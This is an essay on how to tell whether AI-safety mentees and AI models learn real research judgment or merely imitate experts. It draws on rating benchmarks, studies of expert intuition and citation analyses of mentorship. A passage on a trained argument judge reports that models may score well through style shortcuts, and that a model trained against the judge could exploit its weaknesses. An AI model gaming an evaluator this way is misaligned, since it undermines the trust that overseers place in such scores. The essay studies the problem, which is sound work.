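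Cooper reviewed most of her own ratings before she saw anyone else's, and this cut her loss from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also look at ratings by AI models, but felt that these added little. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the group average included her own final ratings. Still, a mentor's first reaction to an argument may contain a good deal of error that rereading the argument could remove.

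Some disagreements remained. One text argued that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. According to one critique, it is odd to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The raters attributed the gap to how convincing they found the example. Since Cooper rated most of the collection alone, a mentee who practised on it would mostly learn her intuitions in cases like this.

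LMCA makes up 60% of the 2026 index. Another 20% comes from a test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it avoids rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. The last 20% comes from multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Both of these tests depend less on anyone's taste, because a contradiction is a mistake whatever the expert thinks of the subject. The best model on the index in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues thought the highest achievable score was about 91.

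They put the ceiling on LMCA alone at about 85, because human ratings are noisy. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A model or mentee that scored 85 would therefore agree with these experts about as closely as the noise in their ratings allows.

### Why the colleagues agreed more

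The figures from the two projects aren't directly comparable, because a loss of 0.14 is a gap between scores and 68% is a share of matching preferences. Still, the raters of arguments seem to have agreed more.

The people who rated the critiques of Aunt Dahlia had an easier task than people who rate research proposals. Everything needed to assess those critiques is on the page, while a proposal's worth depends on how the experiments turn out and what else people will have discovered by then. The raters also spent five to fifteen minutes on even a short critique, and many critiques in the collection were plainly bad.

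The rubric also helped, but a rubric can make raters agree without making them more accurate. For instance, under the LMCA rubric, raters should mainly judge a critique of an ambiguous position by the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. That's a reasonable rule, but another researcher might think that an author who writes ambiguously deserves the criticism. Raters who follow the rule will agree with each other whether or not it is right.

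Finally, the four main raters were close colleagues. By 2026 they all worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and had spent hours discussing how to rate arguments. The researchers who rated proposals came from MATS, a mentoring programme formerly called SERI MATS, and an independent research centre. Close colleagues may agree about an argument because they have all learned to see what is wrong with it, or because they have picked up the same blind spots.

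Suppose two raters' scores correlate 0.8. If everything their scores have in common reflects the real quality of the arguments, each rater's scores correlate about 0.89 with that quality. If half of the shared variation comes from a common prejudice, such as one against arguments that rely on intuition, the correlation with quality drops to about 0.63, even though the raters agree with each other just as well.

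Homophily, the tendency to favour people like oneself or work like one's own, may bias experts' ratings. The LMCA raters wrote some of the critiques themselves, and their long critiques almost always got high ratings. This may be because they are good critics, as one would expect of experts, or because they like critiques that argue the way they do. Their own ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

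The TASTE team relied on resemblance more openly. To pick out good proposals for their researchers to rate, they had an AI model score how similar each one was to proposals by real safety researchers. They judged that this improved the quality of the proposals but made them less novel. A mentor who judges by resemblance will often be right about ordinary ideas but will tend to underrate ideas unlike any they have seen.

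### Getting a good score from style and length

AI models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version of Cooper and colleagues' collection, and these were disproportionately weak. The long critiques that the team wrote have a distinctive style and are almost always strong. The team suspects that a model could do well in "meaningless ways" by picking up on such differences. Raters weren't shown who had written a critique, but they could often tell.

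A mentee practising on these critiques could use the same shortcut, perhaps without noticing. They might improve their score by rating critiques higher if they are long, careful and sound like the team, and lower if they sound like a chatbot. The team made this harder by including some weak critiques that their best AI judges had rated highly.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up on the same data, trained a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to predict the expert ratings and looked at how much of a model's improvement comes from style. Before training, other models' prose easily led it to overrate bad critiques. In one test set, it gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, and to 10% of the human-written critiques rated that low. After training, it gave none of them such a high score.

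The trained model might have learned only to mark down the way AI models write. To check, the authors reworded the critiques, and the trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one, so the improvement doesn't come just from memorising how the critiques were worded. With Mandarin translations, the trained model did worse in two of five tests, though longer training seemed to help. The authors acknowledge that the model could still be using superficial cues that survive a rewrite. They also expect serious trouble if anyone trains a second model to score well with this judge, because the second model could probably find many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A mentee working for a score from an AI judge could exploit its weaknesses too.

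### When does a mentor's intuition deserve trust?

Mentors often react to an idea before they can say why, and a mentee has to decide how much weight to give the reaction. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the situation offers reliable cues and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them. They agreed on this even though Klein had studied fire commanders who chose good plans without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus since the 1990s that intuitive expertise develops only under certain conditions.

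Nurses in one newborn intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. There were real signs to notice, and the nurses had seen many sick babies. By contrast, highly educated experts did no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think this is because history is too complicated for anyone to forecast that far ahead.

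Conceptual research includes tasks of both kinds. A mentor may have read hundreds of arguments with a bad step and heard quickly from colleagues when an objection was mistaken, but may have guessed a dozen times which research direction would matter in twenty years without yet learning whether any guess was right. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise, and they believe it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, can be good with hard figures and much worse at spotting fraud. A mentee therefore has more reason to trust a mentor's feeling that "something is wrong in the third paragraph" than the feeling that a whole research agenda is hopeless.

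Mentors also choose their mentees, and evidence from other professions about selecting people is discouraging. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found expertise among mathematicians, physicists and chess masters, but poor performance among experienced college admissions officers and personnel selectors.

Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and his hunches came true. A mentor can also make a prediction come true. If a mentee drops an idea because the mentor called it a dead end, and nobody else takes it up, the idea goes nowhere and the mentor seems to have been right.

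The mentor's apparent confidence doesn't help much either. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were practically worthless, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when their information fits together, even if the information is poor. A mentor with a tidy theory of alignment could easily feel confident about every idea the theory covers. The TASTE results fit this to some extent, since strong confidence went with only slightly higher agreement before discussion. Confidence was a better guide afterwards, when the researchers had heard at least one other person's reasons.

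Even mentors who have the right skills apply them inconsistently. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgments and tried it on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because they applied the same weights every time. So a copy can be more accurate than an inconsistent expert, but we know that it was in this study only because the patients had independent diagnoses.

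Researchers who study expertise often identify experts by asking their peers. Kahneman and Klein accept this when there is also some evidence that the peers' opinion reflects objective success. For example, firefighters can say that a fire wouldn't have spread so far if a certain captain had been there. People in alignment can say whose judgment they respect, but for much conceptual work they have no comparable outcome to point to.

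### Mentors who are looking for something else

A mentor's rating can also be accurate but a poor measure of conceptual judgment, if the mentor was rating something else. In a forum discussion of MATS, someone speaking for the programme said that mentors' ratings of participants had consistently gone up. A critic guessed that more mentors now wanted people with machine-learning skills, and that MATS had become good at finding them. The MATS speaker replied that this was basically correct, and that a growing number of mentors care mainly about the ability to carry out research and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. The speaker considered this a good thing, and noted that many mentors expect people to learn research taste on the job.

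These remarks come from a forum thread, and the person from the programme had no charts to share, but the remarks suggest that rising ratings at MATS are weak evidence that participants are getting better at conceptual work. A mentor in the same discussion said that participants' careers benefit most from projects that others can easily see and assess, even when the mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. For the latest cohort, this mentor chose people who seemed happy to think without feeling much pressure to produce anything. An applicant with no technical background looked for a mentor who would give them that room to think, but found that most seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis.

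## How can imitation be told from judgment, and has it been found?

A mentee who praises a good argument may have followed it, or may only have recognised the mentor's vocabulary. Most of the good arguments a mentee reads come from the mentor and the mentor's colleagues, so the mentee would usually praise the same arguments in either case. A test therefore needs good arguments that lack the mentor's vocabulary, or bad arguments that use it. Researchers have tried versions of this test on AI models, and a sociologist tried a similar one on physicists. For alignment mentees, there is little evidence besides their own reports.

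### Four memos

Suppose a tester writes two memos about a safety proposal. The sound memo shows that the proposal fails. The flawed memo shows that it fails for some AI systems and concludes that it fails for all of them. The tester then rewrites each memo in the vocabulary of researchers the mentor has never worked with, keeping every step of the argument. In this invented case, a mentee rates the four memos out of 10:

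| | Mentor's vocabulary | Foreign vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 | 5 |
| Flawed | 7 | 3 |

This mentee gives the sound memos an average score of 6.5 and the flawed ones 5, so soundness adds 1.5 points. The memos in the mentor's vocabulary average 7.5 and the others 4, so the vocabulary adds 3.5 points.

The mentee notices quality, since they prefer the sound memo in either vocabulary. A mentor who only discussed work in familiar terms would see the 8 and the 7 and correctly conclude that the mentee can tell the two arguments apart. But the mentee also rates the flawed memo in familiar terms above the sound memo in foreign terms, 7 to 5. People face that choice whenever someone outside their circle has the better argument.

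Four ratings are far too few to diagnose any one mentee. If each rating also varies by about two points for unrelated reasons, such as tiredness, the estimate of either effect has a standard error of 2 points, and even the 3.5-point effect could be due to chance. With 32 memos the standard error falls to about 0.7, but rating them at ten minutes each takes the mentee more than five hours. Studying a group takes much less of each mentee's time. If twenty mentees each rate eight memos from a large pool, the standard error of the group's average is about 0.3, or somewhat more if the effect differs between mentees. A training programme could therefore learn whether its mentees as a group favour their mentors' vocabulary, but not whether any particular mentee does.

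Mentees might also give a foreign memo a low rating because they don't know a term its argument depends on. The tester could ask them to restate each argument before rating it, and count only the memos they restated correctly. Testing people before they start would also help separate the effect of the mentor's feedback from preferences they already had, since applicants have often read the mentor's posts.

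The tester needs to know which memos are sound. Nobody can check the conclusion in conceptual research, but a tester can plant a flaw, such as a contradiction or a word that changes meaning halfway through. This limits the test to spotting bad steps, which is only part of research taste. Rewriting a memo in another vocabulary can also damage its argument, because a technical term sometimes marks a distinction that the argument needs. Someone who knows both vocabularies should compare the versions without being told which argument is meant to be sound.

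A mentee could also copy the mentor's preferences, though vocabulary is easier to copy. To test for this, the tester could write a sound memo against the mentor's favourite research direction and a flawed one in favour of it. The mentor should rate the memos as well. If the mentor also gives 3.5 extra points for vocabulary, the mentee may have learned exactly what the mentor taught.

### An index of expertise that needs no right answers

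Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed a measure that doesn't require anyone to plant flaws. They argued that an expert must respond differently to different cases, and similarly to similar ones. Their index combines the two:

index = variance between different items ÷ variance between repeated ratings of the same item

Giving every memo a score of about 6 makes the fraction's numerator small, and guessing makes its denominator large.

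Suppose the mentee who gave the four memos 8, 5, 7 and 3 rates them again a month later and gives 7, 6, 7 and 4, listed with the sound memos first and the mentor's vocabulary first within each pair. This mentee's index is about 17. A second mentee ignores vocabulary but is less steady, giving 7, 8, 4 and 3 and then 8, 6, 3 and 5. Averaged over both sittings, the second mentee rates the sound memos 3.5 points above the flawed ones, and vocabulary makes no difference. Yet their index is only about 7 because their ratings are less steady, even though they judge the arguments and the first mentee mostly judges vocabulary.

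Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, call a high score on the index necessary for expertise but not sufficient, so they did not mean the index to settle this question. They compared the index with accuracy on two tasks that have right answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, working through each set of problems twice, and twelve golfers putted towards a target from nine places. The correlation between people's rankings on the index and their rankings on accuracy was 0.46 in arithmetic and 0.68 in golf.

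Closeness to the group's average answer was a good indicator of accuracy in both experiments. But the students hadn't all recently learned arithmetic from the same person, so the result may not apply to ratings from colleagues who recently trained under the same mentor.

The index did worse on a task closer to professional judgment. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the danger in weather scenarios. The three groups' scores on the index didn't differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the scores. Perhaps people can rate the danger consistently without knowing much about flying in bad weather.

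The index would be more useful for mentees if the tester repeated each argument in a different vocabulary, so that sensitivity to vocabulary counted as inconsistency. Weiss and colleagues repeated each arithmetic problem unchanged. With only the first set of ratings, the index drops to about 0.4 for the mentee who favours the mentor's vocabulary and is 32 for the second mentee. A mentee who reliably preferred flawed arguments would still get a high score, so someone would have to check which memos the mentee preferred. The tester would also need to leave several weeks between the two versions, because a mentee who recognises an argument will try to rate it as before.

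### A sociologist among physicists

The sociologist Harry Collins first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He couldn't do a calculation or help build a detector, but he could talk about the physics over lunch and thought he could make reasonable technical judgments.

Collins tested this with an imitation game, in which judges read written answers and try to work out who wrote them (*An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, 2016). A gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't tell which, and two thought that Collins was the physicist.

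In 2015 Collins tried a more elaborate version, to see how far his knowledge had faded. A physicist at Cardiff set eight new questions, such as whether one could disentangle the signals from two identical pairs of merging neutron stars if they arrived a second apart. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the shuffled answers out of 32. They gave the gravitational-wave physicists an average of 27, Collins 25, the astronomers and astrophysicists 19, and the social scientists 17. Two social scientists without special knowledge of the field also marked the answers and gave every group between 17 and 20.

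Collins insists that the original game was not a hoax. He says he had "interactional expertise", an understanding of a specialty that people acquire by talking with its specialists, without becoming able to contribute to it. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports the same pattern from a series of imitation games. People who had spent long enough talking with a specialist group could not be distinguished from its practitioners by their language, while people who hadn't were easy to distinguish.

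So a mentor can't tell from fluent answers whether a mentee could produce the work being discussed. But this level of fluency takes much more than repeating passwords. The astronomers down the corridor had attended seminars on gravitational waves and read papers for review committees, but scored only slightly better than the social scientists. A mentee who could answer questions from the mentor's colleagues as well as Collins did would have learned a great deal, and might be a good judge of other people's papers.

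A mistake Collins made suggests what such a mentee might still lack. When he marked the answers himself, he was sure the physicists had misunderstood why one would build a detector underground. He believed the main reason was to escape tiny changes in gravity caused by wind altering the density of the air. Physicists had thought so ten years earlier, but had since decided that ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins missed the change because he no longer took part in their discussions. A physicist who had left the field might have missed it too, but could at least have redone the calculation. A mentee who has only absorbed a mentor's conclusions could go on repeating them for years after the mentor has dropped them.

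The physicists' questions also had answers that specialists agreed on, and Collins could have picked up most of them from earlier conversations. A mentee could likewise pick up answers to questions that the mentor has written about. Talking is a larger part of conceptual research than of building detectors, so the gap between talking fluently about the work and being able to do it is probably smaller in conceptual research. The gap would be clearest on a question that nobody in the mentor's circle has discussed. Collins also had ten years of close contact, while many mentees have a few months.

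Collins's account complicates the four-memo test. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field whose claims most physicists had stopped believing, published a paper reporting a link between gravitational waves and gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked scientists about it and found that he was the only one who had read it. To an outsider, the paper looked like it might merit a Nobel Prize. The specialists ignored it because they knew who Weber was, and Collins counts this knowledge of people as part of technical expertise.

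A mentee who marks down a memo for its unfamiliar vocabulary may likewise be making a reasonable inference. If most good work the mentee has seen uses the mentor's terms, unfamiliar terms are weak evidence that the author hasn't read that work. The tester should therefore tell mentees that one person wrote all the memos and chose the vocabulary at random. If a mentee still gives vocabulary 3.5 points, this inference can't justify it.

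### Does pleasing the boss raise ratings?

The physicists marking the shuffled answers didn't know whose answer they were reading, but a mentor usually does, and may like the person who wrote it. Workplace research suggests that this affects ratings somewhat. In a meta-analysis of influence tactics, Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003) found that ingratiation, which includes flattery, favours and agreeing with someone's opinions, correlated 0.33 with people's ratings in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies.

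A correlation of 0.21 is modest. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, about 57% of people who ingratiate more than average would get above-average ratings, compared with 50% if ingratiation made no difference. The outcomes in the meta-analysis often combined interview ratings, performance ratings and career success, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect on how supervisors rate work. An earlier meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), separated some of these effects and found a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly larger one on liking. The size depended partly on which tactic people used and how transparent it seemed.

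Applicants may gain more from making a good impression than people who already have a place. In a meta-analysis by Barrick and colleagues (2009), impression management correlated 0.47 with interview ratings but only 0.15 with ratings of job performance. A mentor choosing among strangers based on a call and a work sample is in a similar position to the interviewers.

The field correlations don't prove that ingratiation caused the higher ratings, because a supervisor's good opinion might also make an employee friendlier. The laboratory figure is better evidence of causation, but it comes from people who usually have no prior relationship. The overall figures also don't isolate agreement, which is the part of ingratiation closest to imitating a mentor.

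These studies support one assumption of the earlier invented model, that evaluators give some weight to things other than quality. They don't show whether employees stop thinking for themselves as a result, since an employee can compliment the boss and still do careful work.

### AI models as trainees

Researchers can control exactly what an AI model sees before it gives a judgment, which nobody can do with a mentee. Baig and colleagues collected researchers' ratings of safety proposals for their TASTE benchmark. They showed models some of these ratings, then asked the models to predict researchers' preferences between other proposals and justify each prediction in about 100 words. Reading the justifications, the team found that models given sample ratings often relied on simple shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher preferred. The samples made some models more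 accurate, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Opus 5. The team concluded that the models were deriving flawed shortcuts instead of improving their judgment, and left the samples out of the main benchmark.

This looks very much like a mentee who reads a mentor's old verdicts and notes that "she likes interpretability". But the evidence is impressionistic, since it comes from reading the models' justifications, which may not describe what produced their answers. The models were also asked to predict what researchers preferred, so it was reasonable to consider a researcher's favourite techniques, as it would be for a mentee told to guess the mentor's rating.

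Other results from the same project are easier to interpret, because the team changed something that shouldn't matter. Reversing the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the rubric told them, as it had told the human researchers, not to focus on this. When the team removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Telling mentees "don't just copy what I like" may not work either.

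A larger project, Tong, Li and colleagues' *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), trained models on the opinion of a whole research community. The models learned to pick the more cited paper in each of about 720,000 pairs, matched by field and date. Training raised the larger Qwen3 model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking's 81.6%. The model did about as well on papers from 2025, which came out after those in its training data, so it had learned more than a list of famous papers.

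It is less clear what the model had learned. It saw only titles and abstracts, so it could not check whether a paper's argument or experiment held up. In one example, it correctly favoured a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data, partly because algorithms stay useful for longer. This is a sensible basis for predicting citations, but the prediction would have been the same if the algorithm paper had contained a serious error.

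Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact by its expected citations, and cite Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Treating citations as such a verdict is more plausible in fields where later researchers try to build on a result and find out whether it works. In conceptual research, a paper may collect citations because it introduced a widely used term. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) measured taste in empirical AI research by how quickly papers gather citations, and even there they said they suspected the proxy was flawed.

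The team then used their judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. Given a paper's title and abstract, this model writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares each idea with all the others, and the share of comparisons an idea wins becomes its reward. The training doesn't check whether an idea works. In a sample of the model's reasoning, it brainstorms titles and considers how to structure the abstract, which are what the judge will see.

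The trained model's ideas beat those of the untrained model "under ensemble evaluation", which combines several verdicts into one. This is an independent check only if the verdicts don't depend on the judge that trained the model or on a shared sense of what gets cited. Newly generated ideas have no citations yet, so a verdict on their potential impact is also a prediction. The win rates are therefore good evidence that the model learned to propose ideas that evaluators prefer, but weak evidence that it learned to find ideas that would succeed. The same applies when a mentor's friends also like a mentee's ideas.

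### What mentees say

None of these researchers ran a controlled study of alignment mentees, so the evidence about mentees is mostly testimony. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, who mentor a group called Team Shard at MATS, publish several testimonials from former mentees. One, Ariana Azarbal, writes that she learned "how to form my own opinions about alignment", and how to develop hypotheses from them and test those empirically. Another recalls that Turner encouraged her to take her ideas seriously and develop them further.

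This is the opposite of what one would expect from mentors who train people to imitate them, and there's no reason to doubt that the mentees mean it. But the mentors chose what to publish, and the page ends by inviting readers to apply. A mentee who felt like a copy of Turner would be unlikely to write a testimonial or have it posted there. Azarbal is also the only mentee who explicitly says she learned to form her own opinions.

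Most of the research listed on the page is experimental, including work on steering language models by changing their internal activations. Azarbal could test her opinions in experiments, so her experience may not carry over to mentees who do conceptual work.

Another mentee, Alex Infanger, says he grew most in his thinking about how research leads to impact. He gives much of the credit to discussions with Cloud, whom he praises for having "unique takes". Infanger may have learned to think about impact more carefully or adopted some of Cloud's takes, and he might find it hard to tell which.

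The account from the author who started working for finger snaps is in some ways better evidence, because it describes a fault and the author had nothing to advertise. Testimonials like Azarbal's would be more informative if the mentee named one of the mentor's beliefs that they reject and explained why. A mentee who had only learned the mentor's views would find that difficult.

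## When does imitating a mentor help?

A mentee who has picked up a mentor's views without noticing may still be learning well. Michael Polanyi and Thomas Kuhn, who both wrote about how scientists learn, thought that nobody could become a researcher without a good deal of imitation. But they had in mind sciences in which experiments eventually expose wrong ideas, and conceptual research has far fewer such tests.

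### Following a master without knowing why

Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote that "to learn by example is to submit to authority" (quoted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*). He argued that skilled people follow rules they can't state, so a master can't teach those rules by explaining them. The apprentice has to watch and copy, and unconsciously picks up the rules, including some that the master doesn't know about. An apprentice who copied only what the master could justify would miss them, so Polanyi concludes that the apprentice has to imitate uncritically, at least to that extent.

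Imitating a mentor may help a mentee learn research taste. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, wrote that no rules can account for how people find a good idea for starting an inquiry, and that no firm rules exist for verifying or refuting a proposed solution. If he was right, a mentor who dislikes a question may be responding to something real that they can't put into words. A mentee who watches for six months which questions the mentor drops might start dropping the right ones.

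Polanyi's argument also makes it harder to tell imitation from learning. On his account, every apprentice starts by imitating some of the master's style, because nobody has put the reasoning behind the master's preferences into words. For the first few months, a mentee who will develop good judgment may behave identically to one who will only ever imitate.

An apprentice who copies uncritically copies the master's mistakes too. Suppose an apprentice violin maker copies both the way the master taps the wood and the master's habit of working only in the mornings. The apprentice doesn't need to know in advance which habit matters, because they can build a violin in the afternoon and listen to it. The master has also been selling violins for years, which is a reason to copy this master rather than another. A mentor in conceptual alignment research may have an excellent reputation without a comparable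 record of testable results, and the mentee's own work won't produce many either.

Polanyi knew from experience that scientific authorities could be wrong. According to Mars Hill Audio, quantum theory took eleven years to gain final acceptance, and scientists rejected Polanyi's own discovery about adsorption (how gases stick to surfaces) for even longer before it was vindicated. He still thought that science needs such authority and has to accept the risk of mistakes. That risk is easier to accept for a theory about gases, because someone can test it later. A theory about what counts as an agent is harder to test, so a mistaken rejection might last much longer.

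### Learning from worked problems

Students often say that they understood a textbook chapter perfectly but can't solve the problems at the end. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn used this complaint to argue that students learn something from the problems that they can't learn from the chapter. Students get unstuck when they see that a new problem is like one they have already solved.

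Kuhn's main example is Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. The law takes a different form in each situation. For a falling body it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), for a simple pendulum it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), and for a pair of connected oscillators it becomes two equations. A student has to find the forces and masses in an unfamiliar situation, then write down a version of the law they may never have seen. Kuhn thinks students learn to do this from worked examples.

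Researchers also solve new problems by seeing them as like ones already solved. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he learned to see the ball as like the weight on a pendulum. Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's simple ones, and imagined releasing them from each other in mid-swing. Daniel Bernoulli worked out how fast water flows from a hole in a tank by making the flow resemble Huygens's pendulum. The principle behind all three was usually stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn points out that these words would mean very little to someone who didn't know the problems. A pupil could still repeat them without understanding them, which is what Yudkowsky calls guessing the teacher's password.

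In Kuhn's account, students imitate models without copying answers. Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, stresses that he meant people to develop these models further, not imitate them mechanically. Conjugating a verb by following a model in a grammar book adds nothing to the model. Kindi notes that Kuhn preferred to treat his models like precedents in common law, where each new case may differ from the earlier ones and add something to them.

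A mentee in conceptual research can also imitate a mentor's method. Soares tested an account of "reasoning about the real world" against his examples of a hunter-gatherer and a chessboard. A mentee could test a definition of "agent" the same way, by looking for something that is obviously an agent but doesn't meet the definition, and something that obviously isn't an agent but does. The mentee might use this method to reach a conclusion that Soares rejects.

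Kuhn said that this kind of training depends on results, and that it gives a student a "time-tested and group-licensed way of seeing". He argued that in many environments a group that couldn't tell wolves from dogs wouldn't last, and that nuclear physicists who couldn't recognise the track of an electron wouldn't survive as scientists. He was willing to call such a way of seeing knowledge partly because it had worked better than its competitors when tried, and because people could change it when they found it didn't fit their environment.

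A group of conceptual researchers can approve a way of seeing as easily as physicists can, but has more trouble testing it. Counterexamples can partly take the place of experiments. If a definition of an agent includes thermostats, the definition has a problem whatever the mentor thinks. But people have to agree that the counterexample matters, and even Cooper and colleagues' close-knit raters couldn't agree about the one involving missing legs.

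### Szegedy's advice and Olah's reply

Some successful researchers think that mentees listen too much. In the comment that Olah published, Christian Szegedy blamed most of his research errors on listening to his mentors. He said that everybody had initially called most of his best work useless or uninteresting, or had just wished him good luck. He wrote that research ideas have to be either ahead of other people's or contrary to conventional wisdom, and that the second kind takes less skill but more courage. Sergey Gorbunov advised graduate students not to listen to their advisors at all, arguing that established researchers have their own agendas and that graduate school is the only place where students can fail as often as they need to. He admitted that students could use the same advice to justify ignoring his.

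Olah's warning about survivorship bias applies even within one person's memory. Suppose a mentor criticises twenty of a researcher's ideas and the researcher drops them all. Sixteen would have failed and four would have worked, so the mentor was right four times in five. Over the next few years, other people publish the four that would have worked. The researcher then remembers four painful mistakes that came from listening to the mentor, but not the sixteen failures the mentor prevented, because those never happened.

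Olah also replied that scientific maturity and taste vary between people and over a career. He suspected that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own research agenda from the start, while others would thrive. In the invented example, a beginner who goes against the mentor on five of the twenty ideas, chosen more or less at random, can expect one success and four failures from twenty months of work, at four months per idea. A more mature researcher with an equally reliable mentor might pick five that include three of the good ones, because this researcher can tell where the mentor is likely to be wrong.

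Szegedy works in machine learning, where researchers can test whether a mentor was wrong by trying the idea. A conceptual researcher may never learn which four of twenty dropped ideas were good, or that an idea pursued against the mentor's advice was bad. This makes Olah's advice hard to follow as well as Szegedy's, because researchers struggle to judge how mature their taste is without seeing how their choices turned out.

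### What happened to half a million mentees

Several research teams have used publication records to study whether scientists do better by staying close to their mentors. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics between 1960 and 2021.

For each mentor and mentee, Xing and colleagues made a network of all the papers either had written and linked two papers whenever a later paper cited both. The topic distance between the two people is the average number of links on the shortest path from one of the mentee's papers to one of the mentor's. If each has written two papers, and the four shortest paths between them have lengths 1, 2, 2 and 3, the distance is 2. Because this measure depends on who happens to cite whom, they also used a language model to compare the wording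 of titles and abstracts.

Xing and colleagues found that, by either measure and in all three fields, mentees at a moderate distance from their mentors had the most citation impact, while those who stayed very close or went very far had less. Mentees in the top fifth by citations were more likely than others to combine their mentor's topics with new ones of their own.

Mentees seldom surpassed their mentors in the mentors' main topics. Xing and colleagues called a topic primary if the mentor had published more on it than on their median topic, and secondary otherwise. In chemistry, about 39% of mentees had more impact than their mentor in the mentor's secondary topics, but only about 3% did in the primary ones. Some of this gap comes from the definition, since mentors have written more papers on their primary topics, and more papers usually collect more citations. But the most successful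 mentees, who eventually surpassed their mentors, also built their impact in secondary topics early and moved into new topics sooner than other mentees did.

Mentees who wrote many papers with their mentor tended to have lower impact. In chemistry and neuroscience this held for joint papers written after the first five years, and in physics for those written during the first five. Mentees who shared collaborators with their mentor tended to have higher impact in all three fields. These patterns are modest. Even with other facts about the mentee and the mentor included, the full statistical models explained between 16% and 20% of the variation in mentees' impact.

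In an earlier study, *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried harder to separate good mentoring from good students. They grouped mentors who were similar on eleven measures, including citations, number of students and university rank, with one future winner of a scientific prize in each group. They then compared students who had graduated before the prize. After further statistical controls, the future prizewinners' students were 2.1 times as likely as the other mentors' students to win a prize themselves and 1.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences.

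Students did better if their topics differed more from the mentor's, and worse if they wrote a larger share of their papers with the mentor. Going from no joint papers to only joint papers lowered the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5, which cuts the odds to about 22% of what they were. If the log odds fall evenly across that range, a student who writes 40% of their papers with the mentor has odds about a third lower than one who writes 10% with the mentor.

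Kellogg Insight reports Uzzi's view that mentees should use their mentor's tacit knowledge to do original work. This resembles Polanyi's account of apprenticeship, with the addition that the apprentice goes on to do something new. The study's results are consistent with Uzzi's view, but it didn't measure tacit knowledge, and a prizewinner may also be well placed to nominate former students for prizes.

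It also suggests that mentors are hard to judge quickly. For about ten years after graduating, the future prizewinners' students had weaker records than the other students, averaging 28 citations a year against 37. They pulled ahead only after that. Mentors may not be good at spotting independence either. Ma and colleagues cite a study of 62 highly productive mentors, who overwhelmingly said their most successful protégés were the ones whose careers were essentially identical to their own.

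A third study, *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018), looked at 18,856 life scientists, most of them in neuroscience, who each had a graduate mentor and a postdoctoral mentor. It counted scientists as having stayed in research if they went on to train somebody else, which 60% did not. Those who stayed had written papers more similar to each mentor's, even leaving out joint papers, which seems to favour staying close to a mentor. But their two mentors' papers were less similar to each other.

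When Liénard and colleagues included all the factors in one model, resembling the postdoctoral mentor and having two dissimilar mentors were still associated with staying in research. Who the mentor was mattered more, with the odds of staying 8.9% higher for each additional person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade.

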